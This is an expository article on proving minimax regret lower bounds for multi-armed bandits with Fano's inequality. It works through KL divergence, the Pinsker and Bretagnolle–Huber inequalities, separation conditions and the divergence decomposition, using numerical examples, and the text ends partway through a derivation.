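# Regret Lower Bounds for Bandits from Fano's Inequality

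## What does a regret lower bound say, and what is needed to prove one?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions, or *arms*, and each choice earns a random reward. The learner does not know the arms' average rewards and sees only the reward of the arm it picks. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the model to 1933, when William R. Thompson objected to medical trials that keep assigning treatments without using the evidence gathered so far. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. Technology companies now use bandit algorithms to place adverts, set prices and recommend news.

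A learner's *regret* is how much less reward it earns, on average, than it would by always playing the best arm. A regret *lower bound* is a theorem that no learner can guarantee regret below a certain amount. One way to prove one is with Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that limits how often anyone can correctly guess a hidden value from weak evidence.

### The model

A machine has two levers, each of which pays either nothing or 10 dollars. After five pulls of each, the left lever has paid twice and the right lever once, for averages of 4 dollars and 2 dollars. Lattimore and Szepesvári open their book with this record and ask what to do with ten more pulls. The record is only weak evidence that left is better. Suppose one lever pays 40% of the time and the other 30%, with each equally likely to be the better one. The record is then only about 1.56 times as likely if left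 is better as if right is. A player who commits to left has about a 39% chance of being wrong, and being wrong loses a dollar per pull on average. Trying the right lever more would help show which is better, but each of those pulls also loses a dollar on average if left is better.

In general there are $K$ arms and $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner picks an arm $A_t$ and receives a reward $X_t$ drawn from that arm's distribution. The *environment* is the set of all the arms' reward distributions, and it is *stationary* if they stay the same in every round. The learner's *policy* is its rule, possibly randomised, for choosing the next arm from what it has seen so far. The *transcript* is the complete record $H=(A_1,X_1,\dots,A_T,X_T)$. The transcript's probability distribution, called its *law*, depends on both the policy and the environment. For example, if the learner never pulls arm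 3, the transcript contains no direct evidence about that arm.

Write $\mu_a$ for the mean reward of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ for the largest mean. The *gap* of arm $a$ is $\Delta_a=\mu^*-\mu_a$, and $N_a$ is the number of times the learner pulls it. Then the regret is

$$R_T \;=\; T\mu^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_t\Big]\;=\;\sum_{a=1}^{K}\Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[N_a].$$

The second equality holds because each pull of arm $a$ adds $\Delta_a$ to the regret on average, so we can compute regret by counting the pulls of each bad arm and weighting them by $\Delta_a$. The counts $N_a$ are random even when the policy is deterministic, since later choices depend on earlier rewards.

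### Worst cases and averages

No interesting lower bound can hold in every environment for every policy. The policy "always pull arm 1" has zero regret wherever arm 1 is best. It has terrible regret elsewhere, though, and that is where a lower bound can get a grip. Let $R_T(\pi,\nu)$ be the regret of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. The worst-case regret of $\pi$ over a class of environments is $\sup_\nu R_T(\pi,\nu)$, and the *minimax regret* is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee:

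$$R_T^*=\inf_\pi\,\sup_\nu\, R_T(\pi,\nu).$$

The policy is chosen first, so the bad environment can depend on it. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe this as a game in which one player proposes a policy and an opponent looks at it before picking the environment.

A typical theorem from the same book assumes that the rewards are Gaussian with variance 1 and means between 0 and 1, and that $T\ge K-1$. Then for every policy there is an environment in which the regret is at least $\tfrac{1}{27}\sqrt{(K-1)T}$. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 11. The growth rate is more interesting than the constant. Known algorithms achieve worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ on such problems, and the theorem shows that no algorithm can improve the rate to, say, $T^{1/3}$. In *Multi-arm bandits*, Chi (2023) motivates lower bounds with the choice between continuing to look for a better algorithm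 and proving that there is none.

Many algorithms have regret that grows only like $\log T$, which is consistent with the minimax lower bound. Those guarantees hold for a fixed environment as $T$ grows, and they contain a factor that grows without bound as the gaps shrink. In the minimax bound, the bad environment changes with $T$, and its gaps shrink as $T$ grows.

How can anyone reason about the worst environment for a policy they have never seen? The usual trick is to replace the worst case by an average. Put a prior $w$ on the environments, that is, a set of weights adding up to 1. The average of $R_T(\pi,\nu)$ under $w$ is the *Bayesian regret* of $\pi$, and since an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it,

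$$\sup_\nu R_T(\pi,\nu)\;\ge\;\int R_T(\pi,\nu)\,dw(\nu)\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and every prior }w.$$

Any lower bound on the average regret that holds for all policies is therefore a lower bound on the minimax regret. The converse is false, because a policy can have low regret on average and still have high regret in some environment. The argument does not assume that nature picks environments at random. The prior is only a tool for the proof, so the prover can choose whichever one gives the strongest bound. A prior that favours easy environments gives a valid but weak bound.

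In Fano arguments the prior is nearly always uniform on a finite family. We pick $M$ environments, draw a hidden index $J$ uniformly from $1,\dots,M$, and let the learner play in environment $J$. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) calls the choice of family "somewhat of an art", because the family has to meet conflicting aims. A large family and similar environments both make $J$ hard to guess, but the environments must also differ enough that $J$ could be guessed from the actions of a learner with low regret. The proof then needs an upper bound on how much the transcript can reveal about $J$, which Fano's inequality turns into a lower bound on the probability of guessing $J$ wrong.

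### Measuring evidence

All logarithms here are natural, so the unit of information is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

The *entropy* of a random variable with probabilities $p_i$ is $\sum_i p_i\log(1/p_i)$. It measures how uncertain the outcome is. A fair coin has entropy $\log 2\approx0.693$. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is more predictable, so its entropy is only 0.325. An index drawn uniformly from $M$ values has entropy $\log M$, the maximum possible for that many values.

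The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ of the same observation. It is the expected log-likelihood ratio, with the average taken under the first of the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

with an integral over densities in place of the sum for continuous observations. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. If $P$ is the 90% coin and $Q$ the fair one, then $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=0.9\log1.8+0.1\log0.2\approx0.368$. Swapping the two gives $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\approx0.511$. So the order of the arguments matters, and sometimes a great deal: if $P$ can produce an outcome that $Q$ rules out, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is infinite, while the reverse divergence may be quite small.

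What makes this quantity so convenient is that it adds up. For independent observations, the divergence between the two joint distributions is the sum of the divergences for the single observations. (A bandit's rewards are not independent of its earlier choices, but a similar sum over pulls survives there.) For two Gaussians with variance 1 and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_1,1)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu_2,1)\big)=\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2}.$$

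If the means differ by 0.1, one observation contributes 0.005 nats, and it takes 200 observations to accumulate a single nat.

Bernoulli rewards, which are 0 or 1, behave similarly when the gap is small. The divergence from a fair coin to one with mean $\tfrac12+\Delta$ is exactly $-\tfrac12\log(1-4\Delta^2)$, which is close to $2\Delta^2$. For $\Delta=0.1$ it is 0.0204, about four times the Gaussian figure, because a fair coin's variance is $\tfrac14$ rather than 1. Rebeschini, in *Minimax Lower Bounds and Hypothesis Testing*, uses the looser bound $16\Delta^2$ for means $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12+2\Delta$, which is enough to prove the rate. Near a mean of 0 or 1 the variance is smaller, so the constant multiplying $\Delta^2$ is larger.

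The square appears because divergence is never negative and equals zero when the gap is zero, so for a smooth family of distributions its expansion around that minimum starts with a quadratic term. This is the main reason $\sqrt T$ turns up so often in bandit theory. The argument does require smoothness. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of an arm whose reward is its mean plus or minus 1, each with probability one half. Shifting the mean slightly moves both possible rewards to new values, so the divergence is infinite. For such arms, they ask the reader to find a policy whose regret is at most three times the sum of the gaps, however long the game lasts.

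*Mutual information* applies the same idea to a whole family. Let $P_j$ be the law of the transcript in environment $j$, and let $\bar P=\frac1M\sum_jP_j$ be the mixture, which is the law of the transcript to someone who does not know $J$. Then

$$I(J;H)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(P_j\,\|\,\bar P).$$

Suppose two coins have heads probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, $J$ is equally likely to be the index of either, and the transcript is a single flip of coin $J$. The mixture is a fair coin, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats. This equals the drop in uncertainty about $J$, from 0.693 nats before the flip to 0.325 after it.

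The last tool is the *data-processing inequality*. Computing something from the data cannot make two hypotheses easier to tell apart. If $f(X)$ has law $P^f$ when $X$ has law $P$, and $Q^f$ when $X$ has law $Q$, then $\mathrm{KL}(P^f\|Q^f)\le\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$. For example, if we flip either the 90% coin or the fair coin twice, the divergence between the two cases is $2\times0.368\approx0.736$. If we record only whether both flips came up heads, which has probability 0.81 for the 90% coin and 0.25 for the fair coin, the divergence falls only slightly, to 0.691. If we record a fixed answer that ignores the flips, the divergence is zero.

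### Fano's inequality

Let $\hat J$ be any guess at $J$ based on the transcript. Fano's inequality is

$$\Pr(\hat J\ne J)\;\ge\;1-\frac{I(J;H)+\log 2}{\log M}.$$

Scarlett and Cevher interpret Fano's inequality as a comparison between the guesser's initial uncertainty, $\log M$ nats, and the information it receives. To be right most of the time, the guesser must receive nearly $\log M$ nats of information.

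Let $p$ be the probability that the guess is right. The proof compares two ways of producing a pair $(J,H)$. In the real experiment, $J$ is uniform and $H$ comes from environment $J$, so its law given $J$ is $P_J$. In the decoupled experiment, $J$ is again uniform, but $H$ is drawn from the mixture $\bar P$ independently of $J$. The divergence from the real joint law to the decoupled one is $I(J;H)$.

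Now keep just one fact about each pair, namely whether the guess is right. In the real experiment this happens with probability $p$. In the decoupled one it happens with probability $1/M$, because a guess made without any evidence about a uniform index is right one time in $M$. Write $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ for the divergence between two yes-or-no variables with success probabilities $p$ and $q$. Data processing gives

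$$\mathrm{kl}\big(p,\tfrac1M\big)\le I(J;H).$$

Written out, the left side is

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(p,\tfrac1M\big)=p\log M+(1-p)\log\frac{M}{M-1}-h(p),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin with heads probability $p$. The middle term is not negative, and $h(p)$ is at most $\log2$. Hence $p\log M-\log 2\le I(J;H)$, and rearranging gives Fano's inequality.

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive a family of such inequalities by the same two steps, reducing the problem to a yes-or-no event and then bounding the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions. In their version, any fixed distribution $Q$ can replace the mixture $\bar P$. The average divergence to $Q$ is never smaller than the mutual information, so the bound can be weaker but is still valid, and a well-chosen $Q$ often makes the computation much easier.

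Take $M=64$ and a transcript that carries 1 nat about $J$. Since $\log 64\approx4.159$, the error is at least

$$1-\frac{1+0.693}{4.159}\approx0.59.$$

For any policy and any guessing rule, the guess is wrong at least 59% of the time. The shortcuts in the proof weaken the bound only slightly here, since solving $\mathrm{kl}(p,\tfrac1{64})=1$ numerically gives $p\approx0.40$, and so an error probability of at least 0.60.

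The shortcuts weaken the bound more when information is scarce. With no information, a guess among 64 values is wrong with probability $63/64\approx0.98$, but the formula gives a lower bound of only 0.83. The gap comes from the $\log2$, which matters more for small families. At $M=2$ the right side is $-I(J;H)/\log2$, which is never positive, so the inequality has no content. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that $\log(2-\tfrac1M)$ can replace $\log2$. With two environments and no information, this gives an error probability of at least 0.415, while the true value is 0.5. People normally use other tools for two environments, though.

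### Two environments

Let $P$ and $Q$ now be the transcript laws in two environments. A test is an event $A$ on which the tester names the second environment. It errs with probability $P(A)$ in the first environment and $Q(A^c)$ in the second, where $A^c$ is the complement of $A$. Rebeschini shows that the smallest possible sum of these error probabilities is $1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. Here $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|$ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event.

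If the two environments are equally likely, the best test's overall error is half that sum. This is at most $\tfrac12$, because a tester can ignore the transcript, always name the first environment, and be right half the time. With $M$ equally likely environments, the same strategy is wrong with probability $1-\tfrac1M$. With a large family, it may therefore be possible to prove that a learner is almost always mistaken about which environment it is in, which is impossible with only two.

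Total variation is awkward to compute for long records, since unlike KL divergence it does not add up over observations. Two inequalities convert one into the other. Pinsker's inequality is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(A)+Q(A^c)\ge1-\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}.$$

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is

$$P(A)+Q(A^c)\ge\tfrac12\exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\big),$$

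and it also has a slightly sharper form, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{1-\exp(-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q))}$. Both inequalities hold for every event $A$, and they remain true with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ on the right, so a proof can use whichever divergence is smaller. The table gives the lower bound each one puts on the sum of the two errors.

| KL divergence | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Sharper form |
|---|---|---|---|
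| 0.1 | 0.776 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.070 |
| 5 | no bound | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |

Pinsker's inequality is tighter than the Bretagnolle–Huber bound for small divergences, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) puts the crossover at about 1.6. Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous once the divergence reaches 2, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out, whereas the Bretagnolle–Huber bound shrinks but stays positive.

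That difference matters when the answer must be reliable. Chi uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the number of flips needed to tell a fair coin from one with heads probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. Keeping each error probability below $\delta/2$ takes at least $(1-\delta)^2/\varepsilon^2$ flips. This bound has the right dependence on $\varepsilon$, since comparing the average with a threshold succeeds after on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ flips. However, its dependence on $\delta$ is wrong, because it hardly grows as $\delta$ shrinks.

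Jamieson, in *Some Notes on Multi-armed Bandits*, derives the missing logarithm for Gaussian data from the exponential bound. With $n$ observations of variance 1 and a mean of either 0 or $\Delta$, the divergence is $n\Delta^2/2$, and the larger of the two error probabilities is at least $\tfrac14\exp(-n\Delta^2/2)$. For $\Delta=0.1$, any test with 200 observations has an error probability of at least 9% in one of the two cases, and getting both down to 1% takes at least 644 observations.

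In both examples, telling two means apart takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ observations, so a learner with $T$ rounds cannot reliably detect a gap much below $1/\sqrt T$. Jamieson observes that missing a much smaller gap adds almost no regret and that a much larger gap is easy to find, so the hardest gap is around $1/\sqrt T$. At that gap, playing the wrong arm in every round gives regret of about $T\times1/\sqrt T=\sqrt T$.

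## How does low regret identify the environment?

A learner with low regret must have played the best arm most of the time, so its transcript shows which arm was best. So if the transcript carries too little information to identify that arm, the learner cannot have had low regret. To turn this into a proof, we need a family of environments and a rule for guessing the hidden index $J$ from the transcript.

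### The argument on K arms

Take $K$ environments. In environment $j$, arm $j$ pays $\Delta$ on average and every other arm pays 0, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Draw $J$ uniformly and let the learner play $T$ rounds in environment $J$ without knowing $J$. Each pull of an arm other than $J$ loses $\Delta$ on average, so define the cost of a run as

$$L(J,H)=\Delta\,(T-N_J).$$

Its expectation in environment $j$ is the regret there.

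We first check that no course of play is cheap in two environments at once. For $i\ne j$ the counts satisfy $N_i+N_j\le T$, so

$$L(i,H)+L(j,H)=\Delta\,(2T-N_i-N_j)\ge T\Delta.$$

If the regret in environment $j$ is below $T\Delta/2$, then arm $j$ got more than half of the pulls. Two arms cannot both get more than half, so a given sequence of pulls can have regret below $T\Delta/2$ in at most one environment.

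This suggests guessing the most-played arm. Let $\hat J$ be that arm, breaking ties in any way. If the guess is wrong, some other arm got at least as many pulls as arm $J$. Then $N_J\le T/2$, and the run cost at least $T\Delta/2$. Hence

$$\Pr(\hat J\ne J)\le\Pr\big(L(J,H)\ge T\Delta/2\big).$$

Next comes Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a level $c$ by its mean divided by $c$. Taking $c=T\Delta/2$, and then bounding the error probability with Fano's inequality, we get

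$$\mathbb E[L(J,H)]\;\ge\;\frac{T\Delta}{2}\Pr(\hat J\ne J)\;\ge\;\frac{T\Delta}{2}\left(1-\frac{I+\log2}{\log K}\right),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information $I(J;H)$. The left side is the Bayesian regret under the uniform prior, so the right side is also a lower bound on the worst-case regret of every policy.

Suppose there are 64 arms, 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.01, and that the transcript carries at most 1 nat of information about $J$. The error probability is then at least 0.59, as in the earlier example, and a wrong guess means the regret is at least 50. So the expected regret is at least about 30 in some environment.

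The last step is to choose $\Delta$. A larger gap increases the regret from each wrong pull, but it also makes the rewards more informative, which raises $I$. For Gaussian rewards, $I$ is at most a constant times $\Delta^2$ when $K$ and $T$ are fixed. The usual choice is the largest gap that keeps the error probability at $\tfrac12$ or more, which gives a regret of at least $T\Delta/4$. Maximising the whole expression instead gives a slightly larger lower bound. For large $K$, the maximum is where the bound on the error probability equals $\tfrac23$, but the improvement is only about 9%, so people rarely use it.

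The same steps appear in *Manifold-Aware Information Gain and Lower Bounds for Gaussian-Process Bandits* (2026), where the arms are the points of a continuous space and the mean reward is an unknown smooth function. The hidden index is the location of a bump of height $h$. If the regret is $R$, the guess is wrong with probability at most $2R/(Th)$. By Fano's inequality, that probability is at least $\tfrac12$, so $R\ge Th/4$. Tuning the bump involves a trade-off, because a narrower bump has more possible locations but must also be lower for the function to stay smooth.

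### What separation requires

Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, write the argument as a general template for stationary bandits. The prover needs a family and a guess for which

$$\Pr(\text{wrong guess})\le\Pr(\text{regret}\ge c)$$

at some level $c$ proportional to $T$, where "regret" means the cost of a single run. Fano's inequality and Markov's inequality then give an expected regret of at least

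$$c\left(1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log M}\right)$$

for a family of $M$ environments, and the prover looks for the family that makes this largest. They warn that the step from low regret to a correct guess typically fails when the arms' means change over time.

What makes such a guess possible is the separation condition. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, give its classical form, which comes from statistical estimation. If $L(i,a)$ is the loss from decision $a$ in environment $i$, the condition is

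$$L(i,a)+L(j,a)\ge 2c\qquad\text{for all }i\ne j\text{ and every decision }a.$$

In the $K$-armed family, the "decision" is the whole course of play and $c=T\Delta/2$.

The condition is demanding because it must hold for every decision. Suppose we add a safe arm to the family that gives reward $0.9\Delta$ in every environment. A learner that always plays this arm has regret of only $0.1\,T\Delta$ in every environment, and its transcript contains no information about $J$. The condition still holds, but only with $c=0.1\,T\Delta$, so the regret bound is five times smaller. This is not a defect of the proof, because the learner really can achieve regret that low.

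The condition on the sum is convenient but stronger than the proof needs. As Chen and colleagues point out, the classical argument uses it only to conclude that any one decision has loss below $c$ in at most one environment. Losses of 0 and $1.5c$ in two environments satisfy this weaker condition, even though they sum to less than $2c$. Scarlett and Cevher use the weaker form in a theorem on noisy optimisation, where an algorithm queries an unknown function at points of its choice and then returns a single point. If each point is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for at most one of $M$ functions, the worst-case expected error of the returned point is at least $\varepsilon\big(1-(I+\log2)/\log M\big)$. The error is not summed over rounds, because only the returned point counts.

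### The guess is part of the proof

In the proof, an imagined observer who knows the family computes $\hat J$ from the transcript after the game ends. The learner never computes it, need not know that the family exists, and may be running an algorithm that doesn't use hypotheses. In Scarlett and Cevher's diagram of the reduction, the statistical problem and the algorithm's place in it are fixed, while the hidden index and the test around them exist only for the proof.

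Fano's inequality holds for every guess that depends only on the transcript, so the prover can choose the one that makes the rest of the argument easiest. The most-played arm is an odd way to estimate $J$, since it ignores the rewards except through their influence on the learner. But the inequality bounds the error probability of even the best guess from below, and a worse guess errs at least as often.

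The proof can fail if we instead guess the arm with the highest average reward, though that choice is more natural. A learner might play arm $J$ in all but one round and, in that round, get a lucky reward above arm $J$'s average from another arm. The guess would then be wrong, although the regret is only $\Delta$. So we need a guess that can be wrong only when the regret is large.

### Doing without the guess

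The argument above gives away a factor of two. A learner that spreads its pulls evenly over 64 arms has regret $0.98\,T\Delta$, but the proof never charges more than $T\Delta/2$, even for a guess that is certain to be wrong. We can avoid this by working with the pull counts themselves. Writing $\mathbb E_j$ for the expectation in environment $j$, the average regret over the family is exactly

$$T\Delta\left(1-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\mathbb E_j\!\left[\frac{N_j}{T}\right]\right).$$

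Ordinary Fano bounds the average probability of the events "the guess is $j$", each in its own environment. Gerchinovitz and colleagues extend it from events to random variables with values between 0 and 1. The fractions $N_j/T$ are such variables, and they add up to 1, so

$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\mathbb E_j\!\left[\frac{N_j}{T}\right]\le\frac{I+\log2}{\log K}.$$

Substituting this into the formula for the average regret gives

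$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K R_T(\pi,j)\;\ge\;T\Delta\left(1-\frac{I+\log2}{\log K}\right),$$

which is twice the earlier bound. In the example with 64 arms, the guarantee rises from about 30 to about 59. There is no $\hat J$ to construct and no use of Markov's inequality.

Data processing applies to fractions as well as events. To prove this for a variable $Z$ between 0 and 1, Gerchinovitz and colleagues draw an independent uniform number $U$ and use the event $U\le Z$, whose probability is the mean of $Z$. For pull counts, this amounts to picking one of the $T$ rounds at random and guessing the arm that the learner played in it. Given the transcript, the guess is right with probability $N_J/T$, so the expected regret exactly equals $T\Delta$ times the probability of a wrong guess. In this sense the proof of the inequality contains a guess, but applying the inequality doesn't require one.

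Gerchinovitz and colleagues also prove a second version, in which the right side is

$$\frac1K+\sqrt{\frac{I}{\log K}}.$$

With no information, the square-root version gives $1/K$, which is exact. But with 64 arms and 1 nat of information, it gives 0.51, while the version with $\log 2$ gives 0.41. The square-root version also gives a nontrivial bound for two arms when $I$ is small, which the usual form of Fano's inequality never does.

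*Batched Stochastic Linear Bandits with 1-Bit Communication Constraints* (2026) uses a similar argument but treats each pull as a separate guess at the best action. The learner chooses its actions in batches and gets one bit of feedback per batch, so it has at most $i-1$ bits when it chooses batch $i$. If the best action is equally likely to be any of $K'$ candidates, each pull in batch $i$ finds it with probability at most $i/\log_2K'$. With 1,024 candidates, that is at most 10% in the first batch and 50% in the fifth. Every wrong pull adds at least $\tfrac12$ to the regret, so with batches of $B$ pulls the total regret is at least of order $\min\{T,\,B\log K'\}$. Bounding each batch separately helps here because the learner has much less information in the early batches than the full transcript contains.

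### Sparse losses

Gerchinovitz and colleagues developed their inequality partly for a game that is not a bandit, because after each round the learner sees the loss of every action, not only the one it picked. In each round, an opponent assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to each of $K$ actions, and the learner picks an action at the same time. The game is called *non-stochastic* because the opponent can choose any losses in that range and need not draw them from a distribution. Regret here is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. In the sparse version, at most $s$ of the $K$ losses are non-zero in any round.

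They prove that for every strategy there is a sequence of losses, fixed before the game starts, on which the expected regret is at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{sT}{16K},\;\frac1{32}\sqrt{\frac{Ts\log K}{K}}\right\}.$$

The theorem concerns fixed sequences, but the proof uses random ones because some fixed sequence must be at least as bad as the average. In environment $i$, each round begins with a uniformly random choice of $s$ actions. The other actions have loss 0. Each chosen action gets a loss of 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, except that action $i$, when chosen, has loss 1 with probability only $\tfrac12-\varepsilon K/s$. The expected loss of action $i$ is therefore lower than that of every other action by exactly $\varepsilon$. This is the "one better arm" family again, with losses instead of rewards and $\varepsilon$ as the gap.

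The learner sees every loss whatever it does, so its choices have no effect on how much it learns. The $T$ loss vectors are independent, and their divergence from the symmetric case, where no action is better, is at most $4KT\varepsilon^2/s$. The square-root version of the inequality, applied to the fraction of rounds in which the learner picks action $i$, gives an average regret of at least

$$T\varepsilon\left(\frac12-2\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{KT}{s\log K}}\right).$$

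The best $\varepsilon$ makes the bracket equal to $\tfrac14$ and gives the second term of the theorem. If $T$ is small, this $\varepsilon$ is too large for a valid coin, and a smaller one gives the first term. The theorem needs a term like this because a learner that picks actions at random has an expected loss of at most $sT/K$.

The bound matches what algorithms can achieve, up to constants. Kwon and Perchet proved the square-root rate in 2016, but only in the limit of large $T$. They used the central limit theorem and a comparison inequality for Gaussian variables to handle the dependence that sparsity creates between the losses. A single application of Fano's inequality replaces both tools and gives a result that holds for every $T$. However, this argument relies on full feedback. In a bandit, the learner sees only the reward of the arm it plays, so the divergence depends on the policy.

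### When a near miss is good enough

So far the guess has had to name the environment exactly. In *approximate recovery*, it only has to come close, in whatever sense the prover picks. Let $N_{\max}$ be the largest number of environments that any one guess is close to. Scarlett and Cevher show that the probability of not being close is at least

$$1-\frac{I+\log2}{\log(M/N_{\max})}.$$

The guess now only has to be close to the true environment, which is easier, so $\log M$ falls to $\log(M/N_{\max})$. But a guess that is not even close can imply more regret than one that is merely inexact.

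The $K$-armed family shows the tradeoff. Let the guess be a shortlist of the two most-played arms, which is wrong only if it omits arm $J$. If it is wrong, two other arms each got at least as many pulls as arm $J$. Arm $J$ then got at most a third of the pulls, so the regret is at least $\tfrac23T\Delta$ instead of $\tfrac12T\Delta$. With 64 arms and 1 nat of information, the shortlist is wrong with probability at least 0.51, and the regret bound in the running example rises from about 30 to 34. A shortlist of four lowers it to 31. Working directly with the pull counts gives 59, so shortlists are unnecessary for this family.

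Approximate recovery is much more useful when the hidden object is a set. *Blocked Collaborative Bandits* (Pal, Suggala and colleagues, 2023) studies a recommendation system with $m$ users and $K$ items. The system makes $T$ recommendations to each user and may recommend an item to the same user at most $B$ times, so the best plan is to recommend the $T/B$ best items $B$ times each. In the lower-bound construction, all users have the same tastes. Each of the $T/B$ items in a hidden set $S$ has mean reward $\Delta$, and the rest have mean 0.

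Exact recovery works badly on this family because two sets can differ in a single item. A system that recommends the items in one set is wrong about only one item if the other set is the true one, so its regret is low in both environments. Pal and colleagues therefore guess the $T/B$ items with the most recommendations if these items received at least three quarters of all recommendations. Otherwise they guess the empty set. They count the guess as wrong only if it contains at most a quarter of the good items.

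If the guess is wrong but not empty, the cap on each item limits the good items in the guessed set to at most a quarter of all recommendations. The guessed set received three quarters, so at least half went to bad items. If the guess is empty, no set of $T/B$ items received three quarters of the recommendations, so more than a quarter went to items outside $S$. Either way, the regret is at least $mT\Delta/4$. The argument needs the cap because without it, the system could find one good item and recommend it forever with no regret, while the other good items remained unidentified.

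With Fano's inequality for approximate recovery, this gives a regret per user of order

$$\frac{T\sqrt{\log(K/T)}}{B\sqrt m}$$

when $K$ is at least a large constant times $T$. Pal and colleagues combine it with a second lower bound, of order $\sqrt{KB/m}$, which they get from the standard bandit rate. They describe the result as tight only when $T$ is very small or very large. In between, they conjecture that the regret of their algorithm is the true rate and that the lower bound is too weak.

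Accepting approximate guesses can weaken the bound considerably. There are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ ways to choose 10 good items out of 100, so naming the set exactly takes about 30.5 nats. Any fixed guess of 10 items shares at least three items with 6% of these sets. If an overlap of three counts as close, the denominator in Fano's inequality falls to 2.8, and the bound becomes trivial once the transcript carries 2.1 nats. With 10 good items out of 10,000, the denominator is still about 16, so the method is better suited to families in which good items are rare.

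The alternative is to keep exact recovery and remove members of the family until those left are all far apart, which gives a *packing*. Scarlett and Cevher compare the two approaches on sparse linear regression, which means estimating a long vector with few non-zero entries from noisy measurements. The exact-recovery proof must first show that a suitable packing exists, by drawing vectors at random and applying a concentration inequality for random matrices. The approximate-recovery proof takes all sparse vectors of a given form and counts how many lie near any one of them. Both proofs give the same bound up to a constant, and the second is elementary.

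*Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) uses a hidden set of good arms containing half of the $K$ arms, and classifies each arm separately as good or bad from the algorithm's behaviour. An algorithm with near-optimal regret cannot play bad arms too often, which limits the number of bad arms classified as good. A separate argument limits the number of good arms classified as bad. The average error is then below $\tfrac12$ by a fixed margin. Applying Fano's inequality to each arm then shows that the algorithm must have acquired an amount of information at least proportional to $K$.

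## How much can an adaptive learner's transcript reveal?

To apply Fano's inequality, we need an upper bound on $I(J;H)$ that holds for every policy. This would be easy in a fixed experiment, where we would know in advance how many times each arm will be observed, but a bandit learner chooses its arms as it goes. Rebeschini describes each round as drawing a list of rewards, one for each arm. The lists are independent across rounds, but the learner sees only one entry from each, and which one depends on what it has already seen.

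Adaptivity can make it hard to bound the information in a transcript. In *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011) study how well one can estimate a long vector with few non-zero entries from noisy linear measurements, when each measurement may depend on earlier results. A measurement is more informative the better it lines up with the unknown vector, and earlier results can help line up the next one. An upper bound on the information must therefore cover every way of choosing a measurement from past data, which they call "a daunting task". They abandoned Fano's inequality for this problem and tested each entry of the vector separately.

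Bandits with $K$ arms are easier to analyze because the divergence between two transcript laws has an exact formula. This formula depends on the policy only through the average number of times the policy pulls each arm.

### The divergence decomposition

Run the same policy in two environments $\nu$ and $\nu'$, and call the transcript laws $P$ and $P'$. Write $\nu_a$ and $\nu'_a$ for the reward distributions of arm $a$. The *divergence decomposition* is

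$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P')=\sum_{a=1}^K\mathbb E_P[N_a]\;\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\,\|\,\nu'_a).$$

It follows from the *chain rule* for KL divergence. The divergence between two joint laws of $(X,Y)$ is the divergence between the laws of $X$, plus the average divergence between the laws of $Y$ given $X$. Koehler (2026), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds*, proves this for discrete variables by factoring each joint probability into $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ and splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two sums.

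A transcript is a long chain of such observations: an action, a reward, another action, and so on. Let $\pi_t(a\mid h_{t-1})$ be the probability that the policy picks arm $a$ in round $t$ after the history $h_{t-1}$, and let $p_a$ and $p'_a$ be the densities of the rewards. The probability of a whole transcript under $P$ is the product of the factors $\pi_t(a_t\mid h_{t-1})\,p_{a_t}(x_t)$. Under $P'$ the reward densities change, but the policy's factors stay the same, because the learner applies the same rule to the same history whichever environment it is in. They cancel in the ratio:

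$$\log\frac{P(h)}{P'(h)}=\sum_{t=1}^T\log\frac{\pi_t(a_t\mid h_{t-1})\,p_{a_t}(x_t)}{\pi_t(a_t\mid h_{t-1})\,p'_{a_t}(x_t)}=\sum_{t=1}^T\log\frac{p_{a_t}(x_t)}{p'_{a_t}(x_t)}.$$

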